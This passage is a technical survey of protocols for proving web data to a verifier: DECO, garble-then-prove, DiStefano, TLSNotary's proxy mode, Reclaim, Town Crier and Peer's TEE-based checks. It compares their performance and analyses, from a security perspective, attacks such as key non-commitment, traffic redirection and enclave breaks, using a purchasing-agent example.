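Zhang and colleagues tested the price discrimination application on an Amazon order page from November 2018 with a total of 34.28 dollars. The shopper revealed the product, price and date, and hid the name and address. This took 20 blocks of the response and 4 of the request, a total of 384 bytes. The words "Order Total:" next to the price occur only once on the page, which established the price's context. Zhang and colleagues introduce the application as a proof that a price exceeds some threshold, but the version they tested reveals the price itself.

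Such a proof shows what one shopper paid. Evidence of price discrimination requires at least one more proof, from a customer who saw a different price for the same product at about the same time. Shopping agents that work for many customers could collect these proofs far more easily than people can, although the websites might object. Zhang and colleagues note that DECO lets users export data without a site's approval or knowledge, and that users who break the site's terms of service risk civil penalties. The verifier knows which site the user is accessing and can refuse to take part.

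The share-price bet, the most complex of the three, took 13.8 seconds when prover and verifier were in the same region of Amazon's cloud, and 18.6 seconds when one was in Ohio and the other in Oregon. The proof took 13 seconds of the total in both cases. These totals exclude preparation before the session, which added more than 13 seconds between Ohio and Oregon.

All of this is now outdated. TLS 1.3 dropped CBC-HMAC, which the share-price test used. DECO was slower with AES-GCM because the parties had to encrypt the whole request jointly. Between Ohio and Oregon, a 2 KB request took 9.1 seconds, after 18.5 seconds of preparation. Researchers have since found attacks on cryptographic components that DECO used, and its code never became public.

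### Garble first, prove later

DECO's joint computation protects each party against a cheating partner at every step, which adds a lot of overhead. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lightweight Authentication of Web Data via Garble-Then-Prove* that most of this protection is unnecessary. The prover has lasting secrets, such as an API key, but the verifier has only a random key share that becomes useless when the session ends, so it is enough to catch a cheating prover afterwards.

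Their protocol follows the same principle as TLSNotary's check after the connection closes. The prover commits to its inputs and builds ordinary garbled circuits, which are much more efficient. Once the encrypted response is in the verifier's hands, the verifier reveals its secret, and the prover proves in zero knowledge that every value it sent the verifier was correct. This moves the demanding checks into the proof, where each AND gate requires 1 bit of communication, compared with 256 in a garbled circuit.

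Xie and colleagues also cut the circuit for the handshake from 779,213 AND gates to 289,827. Deriving TLS's master secret takes 19 steps of SHA-256, but only 6 involve data that must stay hidden from both parties. The parties can do the other 13 outside the circuit.

For the comparison they had to rebuild the costliest part of DECO themselves, using newer software than Zhang and colleagues had. Both systems ran on small Amazon machines with two virtual processors:

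| Test | DECO, rebuilt | Garble-then-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged, 256 bytes of content | 206 MB | 15.2 MB |
| Data exchanged, 2 KB of content | 476 MB | 33.3 MB |
| Time for 2 KB at 100 Mbps, 50 ms delay | 51.6 s | 4.9 s |
| Time for 2 KB at 1 Gbps, no delay | 11.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Peak memory, 2 KB | 3 GB | 150 MB |

The rebuilt DECO omits some of the original's work, which makes its results look better. But the comparison uses AES-GCM, where DECO was weakest, and its CBC-HMAC version would have narrowed the gap. AES-GCM is still the fairer choice for an agent today because servers mostly use it.

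Xie and colleagues also tested their system on live services. A verifier in California checked account balances at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for provers in 18 cities. The total time ranged from 1.6 to 19.8 seconds, depending mostly on the distance between prover and verifier, and was 7.4 seconds for the prover in Tokyo. Each session exchanged about 18.5 MB.

These times cover everything up to a commitment to the response. A statement such as "the balance is above 1,000 dollars" needs a further proof. That proof is easier than in DECO, where it also had to show that the data was decrypted correctly. Here the parties convert the commitment to a form that suits common proof systems, which takes 0.3 seconds for 2 KB on the slower network.

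The choice of proof system matters because decryption makes up so much of the work. *DECO Research Series #2* (Hussain, 2023) describes a trial of a later version of DECO in which decrypting a single financial report took about 1,700 AES computations, or more than 10 million AND gates. The original DECO used compact proofs that anyone can check in milliseconds, but such proofs are slow to generate and need a lot of memory for computations like AES. The later version uses interactive proofs, in which the prover and verifier exchange messages throughout and discard intermediate results as they go, so memory stays below 1 GB for a response of any size. An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who takes part, but the same is already true of the TLS session.

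Garble-then-prove is in commercial use. *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK* (Xie, 2025) reports that the company Primus Labs had produced 360,000 attestations with software that offers this method and a proxy-based one. Xie recommends running the verifier inside a TEE to make collusion with a prover harder.

### The difficulty of TLS 1.3

Like DECO, garble-then-prove was implemented only for TLS 1.2 when Xie and colleagues published it, with an extension to TLS 1.3 described but not built. How much this matters depends on how TLS use is measured. Xie and colleagues cite figures in which 77 to 79 percent of websites used TLS 1.2 and at most 20 percent used TLS 1.3. *DiStefano*, a paper Celi, Davidson and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, cites Cloudflare data from 2023 in which TLS 1.3 carried 63 percent of secure traffic and TLS 1.2 only 8.7 percent. These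 figures could both be right if busy sites upgraded first. An agent that mostly calls large commercial APIs would then encounter TLS 1.3 more often than the count of websites suggests.

Celi and colleagues argue that no earlier protocol of this type explicitly provided secure support for TLS 1.3. TLS 1.3 changed how the client and server derive their keys, and it encrypts most of the handshake, including the server's certificate and signature. TLS 1.2 sends these unencrypted, so a DECO verifier can inspect them. Decrypting them jointly in TLS 1.3 would be slow because certificates are long.

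Zhang and colleagues had sketched a way around this. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for the handshake and for the data that follows, so the verifier can give the prover the complete handshake keys without endangering the later ones. The prover then decrypts the certificate alone. But the sketch does not specify whether the verifier ever sees proof of the server's signature. In a longer version of their paper, Celi and colleagues describe an attack that would be possible if it doesn't. A dishonest prover could take the verifier's public value and impersonate the server, without ever contacting the supplier. The verifier would then help authenticate a price the prover invented. Celi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have read more into the sketch than Zhang and colleagues intended. DECO's TLS 1.3 version was never built, so the attack applies only to the sketch.

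DiStefano adds that step:

1. Prover and verifier jointly derive the handshake keys, each holding a share.
2. The prover forwards the server's handshake messages to the verifier, still encrypted, and commits to its share.
3. The verifier releases its share, and the prover decrypts the messages and checks the certificate.
4. The prover sends the verifier hashes of the handshake and the server's closing message, which authenticates everything before it. It can also prove in zero knowledge that the signature came from one of a list of approved servers.
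5. The parties jointly derive the keys for the actual data, and again each holds only a share.

From the proof in step 4, the verifier learns that an approved server answered, but not which one. A company's finance department could approve ten suppliers and let the purchasing agent keep its choice private. But if the agent later proves something about a field that only one supplier's API has, it reveals which supplier it chose.

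DiStefano also has a simple way to reveal part of a response. During the session, the prover commits to the random-looking blocks that AES-GCM combines with the text. To show 16 bytes of the response, the prover reveals the matching block. A price field rarely fits exactly into one block, so the buyer may have to show a few neighboring characters as well. Celi and colleagues leave further proofs, including any protection against text shown out of context, to application developers.

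In tests with a MacBook Air as the client and a server-grade machine as the verifier, on a 1 Gbps network with a 16-millisecond delay, preparation took 6.3 seconds and used 220 MB. Once the connection was open, deriving the data keys and preparing to compute tags took about 0.2 seconds. With the client in Paris and the other machines in Seoul, preparation took 10.4 seconds and the two later steps took 1.1 seconds. In both tests, the steps after the connection opened took well under the 10 to 20 seconds that servers typically allow for a handshake.

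Encrypting the request and decrypting the response takes additional time and data. Measured separately for 2 KB, the circuit for this needed 49 seconds of preparation, 0.8 seconds during the session and about 300 MB of data. The 220 MB total for preparation evidently excludes this circuit, since the circuit alone needs more. DiStefano is therefore quick while the server is waiting, but it needs far more data than garble-then-prove does for TLS 1.2.

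The two approaches are compatible in principle. Celi and colleagues did not adopt the smaller handshake circuit because their software library can't release intermediate results while a circuit is running. They think a tool that could do this securely should be the priority for future work. Xie and colleagues expect their own handshake to need about 1.5 times as much data under TLS 1.3 as under TLS 1.2.

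### Using these proofs with agents

An agent that places orders needs more protection than one that only reads prices. In the basic version of garble-then-prove, a malicious verifier can introduce errors into the encrypted request. The prover discovers this after the session, which is soon enough for a price query but too late if the supplier has already accepted an altered order. Xie and colleagues describe a variant that prevents such changes without extra communication, and a purchasing agent should use it.

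Some agents call services through a router, an intermediary that selects a service and helps build the request. *TrustedARI* (2026) proposes such a router and finds DECO and its successors poorly suited to it. Either the router sees the unencrypted request, including the API key, or the parties have to prove large parts of the session, which takes too many resources to be practical.

The statements also have to be simple. "The number in this field is below 650" is easy to prove, though somebody has to write and check a template for each API. Much of what an agent reads is prose, with no fixed field to test for a claim such as "the supplier's terms allow returns within 30 days". Proving that claim without showing the page would mean running something like a language model inside the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes TEEs as the only practical method currently available for large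 computations on private web data.

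## Proxy-based proofs: Reclaim and TLSNotary's proxy mode

Most of the work in MPC-TLS and DECO goes into keeping the complete session keys from the prover until the verifier has the response. A proxy-based proof lets the prover, here the agent, have the keys from the start, but routes the traffic between the agent and the supplier's server through the verifier. The verifier forwards the encrypted traffic in both directions and keeps a copy, which it can't read because only the agent and the server have the keys.

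Suppose the server quotes 712 dollars and the buyer wants evidence of 612. The buyer can encrypt a false record with a valid tag, but it won't match the server's record, which the verifier copied before passing it on. The buyer could still lie about what the recorded ciphertext contains, so it has to prove the contents. It can prove in zero knowledge that the ciphertext decrypts to text containing a certain price, and keep everything else hidden. If the response contains nothing private, the buyer can instead give the verifier the key for server-to-buyer traffic, as on TLSNotary's fast path. The API key in the request stays secret either way.

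Zhang and colleagues described a proxy in an appendix to the DECO paper, as a faster option for large AES-GCM records. In their version, the prover and verifier still perform the handshake jointly. The prover then commits to its key share, the verifier reveals the other share, and the prover continues alone with the full key. Later designs also dropped the joint handshake. Reclaim Protocol, a company that provides proofs of web data, built its original product on a plain proxy. TLSNotary launched a proxy mode in April 2026, but MPC-TLS remains its default.

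### How TLSNotary checks a recorded session

In TLSNotary's version, the prover and verifier first set up the circuits for their zero-knowledge proofs, which takes much less data than the garbled circuits of MPC-TLS. The prover then holds an ordinary TLS 1.2 session with the server through the verifier. When the session ends, the prover has to show that it is using the keys from that session and no others. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* and the project's documentation page, TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, set out three steps:

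1. **Key derivation.** The prover proves that it knows a master secret from which the session keys follow. The master secret is the only hidden input. The other inputs are the random values and message hashes of the handshake, which the verifier has in its recording. The same computation produces two check values, one for the client and one for the server.
2. **Finished messages.** Client and server each end the handshake with an encrypted "Finished" message, which contains a check value computed from the master secret and all earlier handshake messages. The verifier has both messages in its recording. They must decrypt, under the keys from step 1, to the check values from step 1. A made-up master secret would give different values, so this ties the proof to the session that the verifier saw.
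3. **Authentication tags.** The prover gives the verifier the number *H* for the server's records, from which AES-GCM computes their tags, and proves that it is correct. The verifier recomputes the tag of every data record that the server sent and compares it with the recorded one.

In an early version of MPC-TLS, a verifier that learned *H* could alter the buyer's order. Here *H* applies only to data the server sends, so the verifier can't use it to authenticate a request.

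The buyer can now reveal the price field and hide the rest, as in MPC-TLS. But it can't hide the supplier's identity from the verifier, because the verifier itself opens the connection to the supplier's server.

### One ciphertext, two texts

Step 1 takes some computing, but with AES-GCM it isn't safe to accept just any key under which the recorded ciphertext decrypts with a correct tag. A cheater can find a second key under which the same ciphertext decrypts to a different text, also with a correct tag. DECO had to guard against the same weakness.

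The weakness lies in the simple arithmetic of the tag. For a single block of ciphertext *X*, leaving out some details, the tag is *X·H ⊕ S*, where the number *H* and the mask *S* both depend on the key. Suppose a cheater knows two keys, one with *H* and *S* and the other with *H′* and *S′*. It wants a block for which both give the same tag:

*X·H ⊕ S = X·H′ ⊕ S′*

The solution is *X = (S ⊕ S′) / (H ⊕ H′)*. The cheater needs only one block of a longer message for this trick. Cryptographers therefore say AES-GCM is not key-committing.

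The trick requires control over the ciphertext, but in the laptop case the supplier's server produces the ciphertext of the quote. Luo, Jia and colleagues show in *Proxying Is Enough* how a cheating client could get around this. The client knows the session key as soon as the handshake ends, so it can work out which text the server would have to send for the trick to work. It can then use another connection to change the data on the server so that the server sends that text. In their example, a bank customer moves money until the balance is 10, then decrypts the server's response with a second key that makes the balance read 1,000.

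A laptop buyer can't change the supplier's price, but it writes its own requests, so it fully controls their ciphertext. It might ask for a quote on 500 laptops and later open the same ciphertext as a request for 40. The arbitrator would then see the genuine low price next to the wrong quantity.

DECO's proxy prevents this with the commitment to the key share, and TLSNotary with the proof of key derivation. *ORIGO* (Ernstberger, Lauinger et al., 2025) uses the same remedy for TLS 1.3. The prover reveals the handshake keys so that the verifier can check the certificate directly. The proof then only has to cover the last steps of the key derivation, which take 12 runs of SHA-256 before further optimizations. For a 1.4 KB response, the prover and verifier exchanged 2.4 KB of data during the session, 375 times less than with the best earlier system in the comparison.

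### When the format of a web page is protection enough

Luo and colleagues argue that most web traffic doesn't need the proof of key derivation. Omitting it would save a good deal of time. In the figures they collected, that proof took 1.08 of ORIGO's 1.69 seconds, not counting preparation.

Their argument relies on the header at the start of every HTTP response. Its first 54 bytes normally contain a status code and the date, and almost everything else in them is fixed. A false key would have to decrypt the ciphertext of these bytes to another acceptable header. Luo and colleagues count 63 possible status codes and allow an hour for the response to arrive, which makes 63 × 3,600 = 226,800 acceptable headers out of 2⁴³² possible strings of 54 bytes. They call such a beginning "variable padding" and prove that it protects both AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, the other common TLS cipher.

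They calculate that a cheater who makes *q* encryption attempts has at most about a *q²/2²²¹* chance of success. Even with 2⁸⁰ attempts (about 10²⁴), that chance is below one in 10¹⁸. The calculation uses 56 bytes when it should use 54, but the correct length gives *q²/2²⁰⁵*, which is still safe.

This protection works only if the verifier checks the header, the prover opens the header and the price with the same key, and the server sends the date near the beginning of its response. The HTTP standard only calls sending the date early good practice, but the two most popular web servers, Apache and Nginx, do it.

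For traffic without such a header, Luo and colleagues consider a weaker requirement that they call context unforgeability. It applies when the client cannot influence the response once the session has begun, as with a person's age or a share price. The client gets a ciphertext and its true key and nonce, a number that makes each encryption different. The client must not be able to find another key and nonce under which the ciphertext decrypts with a correct tag.

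ChaCha20-Poly1305 meets this requirement, with a chance of forgery of at most *q/2¹²⁸*, but AES-GCM does not. A cheater can pick any key, calculate the mask that would make the tag fit, and run AES backwards to find the nonce that produces this mask. The result has to end in a fixed 32-bit value, so about one key in 4.3 billion works, and a computer can easily search that many. The decrypted text will usually be gibberish, but the tag will still verify. Ernstberger and colleagues note that the attack is specific to TLS 1.3, because in TLS 1.2 part of the nonce is sent unencrypted in each record, so the cheater can't choose it freely.

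A verifier can see in the handshake which cipher the two sides agreed on, so it could require ChaCha20-Poly1305 for data that the client can't change.

### How Reclaim applies the analysis

Reclaim calls the verifier an attestor. For each website, a developer writes a set of instructions called a provider. *Is Reclaim Secure?* (Syed, 2025) explains that a provider specifies how to build the request, which parts of it are secret and what the response must contain. For the laptop, the provider would name the quote API, mark the API key as secret and require the price in the "quote" object. The attestor compares the revealed text with these instructions and signs the claim.

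Reclaim Protocol's *Proxying Is Enough*, a blog post named after the paper, describes stricter rules than the paper assumes. The attestor accepts only responses with status code 200 (success) and a timestamp from the last ten minutes, which leaves 600 acceptable headers instead of 226,800. The user commits to the web address before the handshake, then reveals it in the request along with the HTTP version and a connection setting. These parts total at least 41 characters and have only one acceptable value.

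The post concludes that proxying is secure "beyond any doubt", which is too strong for requests. With 41 fixed characters, the formula from Luo and colleagues gives a bound of *q²/2¹³⁷*, which provides no guarantee beyond about 2⁶⁸ attempts. Reclaim Protocol writes that all the computers on the planet would need the age of the universe to break this. But another of its posts estimates the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second, enough for 2⁶⁸ simple operations in less than a second. This doesn't mean that a practical attack exists, because the bound may be loose and the cheater would have to finish the search before the server closed the connection.

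The other post, *Unpacking a Theoretical Attack on Reclaim Protocol* (Kutsenok, 2025), deals with a more specific problem. For AES-GCM, Reclaim's software proved the contents of each 16-byte block separately. A cheater could therefore use the true key for the header and a false one for the block with the price, so the header would not protect against a false price. Kutsenok replies that every provider must make the user reveal at least 16 bytes that surround the target data and that the attestor knows in advance. A false key would turn these bytes into gibberish.

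Finding a false key that fits 16 given bytes takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ in Kutsenok's estimate but still infeasible. But the reply doesn't cover a string that runs across two blocks. If the known bytes end with one block and the price starts the next, a cheater who can change keys between blocks has to match only the six characters of "612.00". That takes about 2⁴⁸ attempts, which a cluster of rented processors could make. Requiring the prover to use the proven session key for every block, as TLSNotary's proxy mode does, prevents this attack.

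None of this protects against a dishonest attestor. Syed acknowledges that a compromised attestor could sign fake proofs, and that the only protection is to use several attestors or run one's own. Reclaim now also runs attestors inside TEEs, according to its *Trust Center*. Users lose some privacy when they work through Reclaim's own app, because the company keeps the finished proof unencrypted on its servers for up to three days, unless the application that requested the proof has arranged to receive it directly.

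### Redirecting the verifier's connection

A proof about the recorded ciphertext is worthless if the ciphertext didn't come from the supplier's server. The server signs only the handshake, and in a proxy-based session the buyer has the keys to produce valid records after that. If the buyer can control the connection between the verifier and the server, it can cheat as follows:

1. It diverts the verifier's traffic to a machine of its own.
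2. This machine passes the handshake on to the real server and back, so the verifier sees the supplier's genuine certificate and signature.
3. After the handshake, the machine stops forwarding the server's records and sends its own, which quote 612 dollars and have valid tags.

Every later check succeeds, including TLSNotary's three steps, because the keys are genuine. Luo and colleagues outline this attack and note that it works even if the verifier knows the server's certificate beforehand. The attack fails against MPC-TLS because the buyer gets the complete keys too late.

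There are two main ways to divert the traffic. The first is to tamper with DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. The certificate check stops a fake website that conducts its own handshake, because that website can't sign with the real one's key, but it doesn't stop a fake website that relays the real handshake. Kutsenok (2025) argues in *Addressing Fake Website Attacks* that the check prevents DNS diversion, but this holds only when the fake website conducts its own handshake.

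The second way is to exploit BGP, the protocol large networks use to share which addresses they can reach. A network can falsely announce that traffic for the supplier should go through it, and other networks may then send it that traffic. Kutsenok cites a 2018 case in which hackers used this method to steal $160,000 from users of a cryptocurrency wallet.

TLSNotary calls such redirection a well-understood class of attack that isn't specific to its software. But ordinary TLS protects a client whose traffic is redirected through an attacker, because the attacker doesn't have the session keys. A proxy verifier lacks this protection because the party it has to guard against has the keys.

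Several measures make the attack harder. Reclaim's attestor monitors BGP announcements while the user creates a proof and drops the connection if the route to the website changes suspiciously. The attestor relies on a service that collects announcements from networks around the world and, by Kutsenok's account, identifies about 75 percent of hijacking attempts in the median case. Zhang and colleagues suggest placing verifiers in different parts of the world and revoking proofs if an attack is discovered later. Ernstberger and colleagues propose choosing the verifier at random from a pool so that the client can't prepare a particular route.

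Few people would hijack internet routes for $4,000, but an insider could have a much easier method. If the contractor who operates the purchasing agent also administers the company's network, and the finance department runs its verifier on that network, the contractor might only need to change one DNS entry to redirect the verifier's traffic. The department should put the verifier on a network that the contractor doesn't control.

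Shared hosting creates another weakness. Many websites share a delivery service, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which uses the host name in a request to decide which site's content to send. Zellic's *Claim spoofing via lack of SNI/host validation*, an audit finding rated critical, reports that Reclaim's software checked the address it connected to but not the host name, so an attacker could pass off content from their own site as another site's.

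### The website sees the verifier

In MPC-TLS, the server receives a connection from the agent's own network address. In proxy mode, the connection comes from the verifier's address, and many websites block data center addresses to keep out bots. TLSNotary mentions the common workaround of sending the traffic through a home internet connection. But this adds another intermediary between the verifier and the website, which is where someone could redirect the traffic.

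MPC-TLS has less of an advantage here for agents than for people at home, because many agents run in data centers themselves. With a proxy, however, if a supplier accepts an API key only from registered addresses, the buyer would have to register the verifier's address too. A verifier that serves thousands of agents would also look to a website like one extremely busy client.

### How much faster proxy mode is

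TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks*, from May 2026, compares the two modes on one desktop computer with simulated networks. Each test sent a 1 KB request and received a 2 KB response, with one byte hidden in each direction so that the faster full-reveal path didn't apply. The times are averages of ten runs:

| Connection | MPC-TLS, native program | Proxy mode, native program | MPC-TLS, browser | Proxy mode, browser |
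|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s | 15.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s | 11.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Fiber | 3.6 s | 1.0 s | 4.8 s | 1.4 s |

Proxy mode is nine times as fast as MPC-TLS on cable but less than four times as fast on fiber. Most of the difference comes from the 30 MB that an MPC-TLS prover uploads before the session. At 5 megabits per second, the upload takes about 52 seconds, and proxy mode is 12.5 times as fast. At 1 gigabit per second, the upload takes about one second, and proxy mode is 1.8 times as fast.

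Longer delays also shrink proxy mode's relative advantage. Each additional millisecond of delay slows MPC-TLS about twice as much as proxy mode, because MPC-TLS needs more rounds of messages. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, MPC-TLS takes 13.3 seconds and proxy mode takes 6.2.

Proxy mode's advantage also shrinks as responses get larger, because both modes use the same kind of zero-knowledge proof to hide part of a response. On a 100 Mbps connection, an extra 50 KB adds about 1.2 seconds to MPC-TLS and 1.5 seconds to proxy mode. Since proxy mode starts from a much shorter time, it goes from 3.6 times as fast as MPC-TLS at 1 KB to twice as fast at 51 KB. An agent that can show the verifier the whole response avoids this added time. In a separate test on a cable connection, TLSNotary found that proxy mode took about 1.6 seconds for any response from 1 to 51 KB when the whole response was shown,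 compared with 4.56 seconds at 51 KB with one byte hidden.

Simulated networks leave out much of what slows down a real service, and implementations differ widely. Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, needed about 30 seconds to verify a payment with an older proxy system, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026). Peer has since moved payment verification into secure hardware.

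A proxy helps agents more than it helps in these short exchanges. An agent behind a proxy has the keys, so it can read each response at once and write its next request in the same session, without the extra joint computation that MPC-TLS would need. Long requests also add much less overhead than in MPC-TLS, because the proxy only forwards the encrypted text and the prover adds a proof for the parts it wants to show.

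*TrustedARI* points out that when an agent calls a service through a router, the router has to know which service it is and bill for its use during the call, and that existing proxy-based systems don't support this.

An operator can switch between proxy mode and MPC-TLS by changing a configuration setting in TLSNotary's software. A purchasing agent could therefore use the proxy for the many prices it only compares and MPC-TLS for the quote on which it places an order.

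## Witnesses in secure hardware: Town Crier and Peer

The witness can also be a program inside a TEE. It makes the HTTPS request itself, reads the response as plain text and signs a statement of what it received. The session keys stay inside the TEE's isolated area, usually called the enclave, so even the machine's owner can't use them to change a quoted price from $712 to $612.

This removes most of the other methods' overhead, because nobody has to garble a circuit or prove in zero knowledge what a ciphertext contains. A call can therefore take little longer than an ordinary one. The program can work with any version of TLS and run any test on the response, such as searching a page of prose for a 30-day return policy. But it reads the whole response, and it needs the buyer's API key to send the request. In VET, Grigor and colleagues tested a TEE proxy of this kind for agents' calls.

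### Town Crier

Fan Zhang, later the first author of DECO, and colleagues presented Town Crier in 2016 as a way to bring web data to smart contracts. It runs on SGX, Intel's version of a TEE. Suppose a smart contract is to pay the laptop supplier at the quoted price. It would get the quote like this:

1. **Setup.** The program in the enclave generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside. The processor signs a hash of the program together with the public key. This signed statement is a hardware attestation. It describes a program, whereas a notary's attestation describes a web session.
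2. **Checking the program.** Anyone who wants to rely on Town Crier reads its source code, computes the program's hash and compares it with the signed one. A smart contract would find this check expensive, so people do it themselves before they use the service.
3. **Request.** The buyer's contract asks Town Crier's contract for the price. The enclave has no network connection of its own, so an ordinary program on the same machine, the relay, picks up the request from the blockchain and passes it in.
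4. **HTTPS session.** The enclave opens a TLS connection to the supplier through the relay and checks the certificate. The relay sees only encrypted records.
5. **Signed datagram.** The enclave extracts the price and signs it together with the details of the request. Town Crier's developers call the signed message a datagram. The relay sends it to the blockchain, where Town Crier's contract checks the signature and passes on the price.

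In *Using TEEs without trusting them*, Zhang (2024) writes the hardware attestation as *Σ[Hash(X) ‖ Data]*, a signature over program *X*'s hash and some data that *X* supplies. In Town Crier, the data include the enclave's public key, so an arbitrator can follow a chain from Intel to the processor, from the processor to the program and its key, and from the key to the price.

If the supplier's API requires a key, the buyer encrypts it with the enclave's public key and includes it in the request. The request can sit on a public blockchain because only the enclave can decrypt the key. The enclave also trims the response to the requested figure because, according to Town Crier's website, longer messages cost more on Ethereum. Anyone who relies on the datagram has to be satisfied that the enclave's program selects the right field, whereas in DECO the buyer has to prove that the price came from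 that field.

The relay can't alter a datagram, but its operator could withhold unwelcome quotes. Otherwise, according to the Town Crier website, users need only believe that "SGX is properly implemented". A public alpha version of Town Crier opened on Ethereum in 2017, with queries for cryptocurrency prices (Hacking Distributed, 2017). DECO followed two years later and needed no special hardware.

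### Peer's move from zkTLS to a TEE

Peer moved in the opposite direction, from zkTLS to secure hardware. On its exchange, a seller deposits cryptocurrency in a smart contract, and a buyer pays the seller ordinary money through a service such as Venmo. The contract releases the cryptocurrency when it has evidence of the payment. Documentation from when Peer was called ZKP2P describes how this worked under zkTLS. The buyer produced a proof, Peer's attestation service checked it and signed a statement, and the contract checked the signature.

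In 2026 Peer moved this check into AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Peer's browser extension now encrypts the buyer's login session to the enclave's key. The enclave logs in to the payment service, finds the payment, compares it with the expected details and signs the statement. Peer reported that checks went from about thirty seconds to under a second.

According to Peer's write-up, which TLSNotary quotes and summarizes, the enclave stores nothing, holds the login in memory for about a second and sends out only the signed statement. Peer concludes that "the privacy guarantees are identical to zkTLS, with better UX". On the ZK Podcast, Peer's Richard Liang discussed why this "ephemeral privacy" makes TEEs a good fit for the company.

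Peer alone used to hold the signing key, so one corrupt operator could have confirmed a payment that never happened. Now the enclave receives the key only after Amazon's hardware has attested to the program it runs, which makes a false statement harder to produce.

TLSNotary objects that the enclave weakens the buyer's privacy. With zkTLS, the buyer's login went only to the payment service, and the buyer's own device decrypted the response. The enclave handles the login and the response as plain text on a machine that belongs to Amazon, so the buyer depends on the hardware and its vendor to keep them secret. Someone who subverted Amazon's signing system could present a false hardware attestation, and the extension would then encrypt the login directly to the thief, even though every signature verified. TLSNotary adds that a government could compel Amazon to use its signing key and forbid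 it to say so.

TLSNotary develops a competing technology and admits it is not neutral, but it is right that its guarantee differs in kind from Peer's, because no failure at Amazon can expose a login that never reached Amazon. Its argument about speed also has merit, since its proxy mode is only a second or two slower than Peer's enclave. Its warning that users can't tell whether Peer's extension checks the hardware attestation is weaker, because an extension that reads the login session could steal it under either design.

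Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, who are outside this dispute, also make a respectable case for hardware. Their paper, *Confidential Computing Proofs*, presents attested hardware as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs that also offers strong privacy and integrity. However, they wrote it at Microsoft, which rents out such hardware.

### What Peer's software checks

Peer says that trust in it has moved to the fact that "this exact code ran in isolated hardware", but the check in its published client software establishes less. Amazon's hardware attestations contain several measurements, including PCR0, which is a hash of the enclave's program image, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*. AWS says that another measurement, PCR8, covers only the certificate used to sign the image.

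ZKP2P's published client software compares PCR8 with an expected value. This check passes for any program signed with Peer's certificate, including one that Peer, or someone who stole its signing key, had altered to copy logins. A client could also check PCR0, but it would then need an update for every new enclave version. It would also need source code to compare with the hash, and Peer had not published that code by June 2026, when TLSNotary wrote its reply.

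The encrypted login also needs protection because, according to ZKP2P's instructions, the enclave will accept it repeatedly until the payment service ends the session. Someone who obtained a copy couldn't read it but could submit it again, and ZKP2P advises users to treat such a leak like the loss of the login itself. The software supports fifteen banks and payment services. For many of them, including PayPal, Chase and Bank of America, the enclave receives the browser's cookie, which can give access to far more than a single payment.

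Peer could have run the zkTLS verifier inside the enclave, as TLSNotary proposes. This would have kept the login on the buyer's device and still protected Peer's signing key. *Verification of Lightning Network Channel Balances with Trusted Execution Environments (TEE)* (2025) compares similar options for proving bitcoin balances: combining a TEE with zkTLS, or letting the enclave sign its report directly.

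### Reclaim's two enclaves

Reclaim began with a plain proxy and now divides the client's side of a TLS session between two enclaves, which Reclaim Protocol's *Reclaim TEE* calls TEE_K and TEE_T. TEE_K does the encryption and decryption and holds all the TLS keys, whereas MPC-TLS splits them. TEE_T, called TEE_A on newer pages, computes and checks the authentication tags. It doesn't need the keys because an AES-GCM tag can be computed from just the ciphertext and the values *H* and *S*.

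At the start of a session, the two enclaves check each other's hardware attestations. TEE_K then sets up the TLS connection with the website, and the client supplies a request with the private data masked. After the response arrives, the client generates zero-knowledge proofs about the parts it wants to show. An attestor checks these proofs and the enclaves' evidence, then signs the claim.

The design depends on the enclaves staying separate. A design note by Reclaim Protocol assumes that nobody colludes, including the cloud providers, that the two enclaves have independent hosts, and that no attacker can steal data from both during a session. It also assumes that both enclaves follow the protocol. The joint computation keeps secrets from an enclave that follows the protocol but inspects the data it receives. The note omits protection against an enclave that deviates from it, on the grounds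 that programs in TEEs "cannot be malicious".

That means the evidence could be forged if either enclave is compromised. Because AES-GCM encrypts by XOR, a buyer who knows the position of the 7 in 712 can change it to a 6 without any key by flipping one bit of the ciphertext. The tag check would normally catch the change, but a compromised TEE_T could approve it. A compromised TEE_K has the keys to encrypt 612 with a valid tag. Based on the published description, splitting the work makes it harder to steal secrets but not obviously harder to forge a quote.

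The hosting also falls short of the design note. Reclaim Protocol's *Subprocessors* lists Google Cloud as the host of both enclaves, and Reclaim Protocol's *TEE Check* states that both use SEV, AMD's TEE technology. A single flaw in AMD's chips could therefore affect both TEE_K and TEE_T. *TEE Check* also states that users still have to trust AMD and Google.

Reclaim is more open than Peer about its code. Anyone can rebuild the enclaves' programs from the published source and compare the hashes, and a user can look up which version handled a particular session. Reclaim released five versions of TEE_K between 24 August and 21 October 2026, so an arbitrator would need to check the version that ran on the day of the quote.

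When people log in on their own devices, their credentials stay on those devices. An agent on a server would more likely use Reclaim's server software, which runs the whole browser session in another enclave, so the credentials are inside the secure hardware, much as they are with Peer.

### What happens when an enclave breaks

An attacker who extracts the enclave's signing key can produce a signed quote of 612 dollars without contacting the supplier. The attacker can also backdate the quote, unless an outside record shows when each attestation was made. Genuine attestations under the same key then lose much of their value as evidence, because an arbitrator can't tell them from forgeries.

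An attacker who can read an enclave's memory but can't sign with its key may still learn the buyer's API key and the supplier's prices. Every attestation would stay accurate, and nothing in the evidence would reveal the theft. The buyer could replace the API key but couldn't make the prices secret again. An enclave that runs only a zkTLS verifier doesn't hold this plaintext.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack placed a small device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than about $1,000. These processors encrypt what they store in memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. By watching or manipulating the encrypted memory, the researchers could access data the enclave should have protected. In some cases they recovered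 the key an Intel machine uses to sign its hardware attestations.

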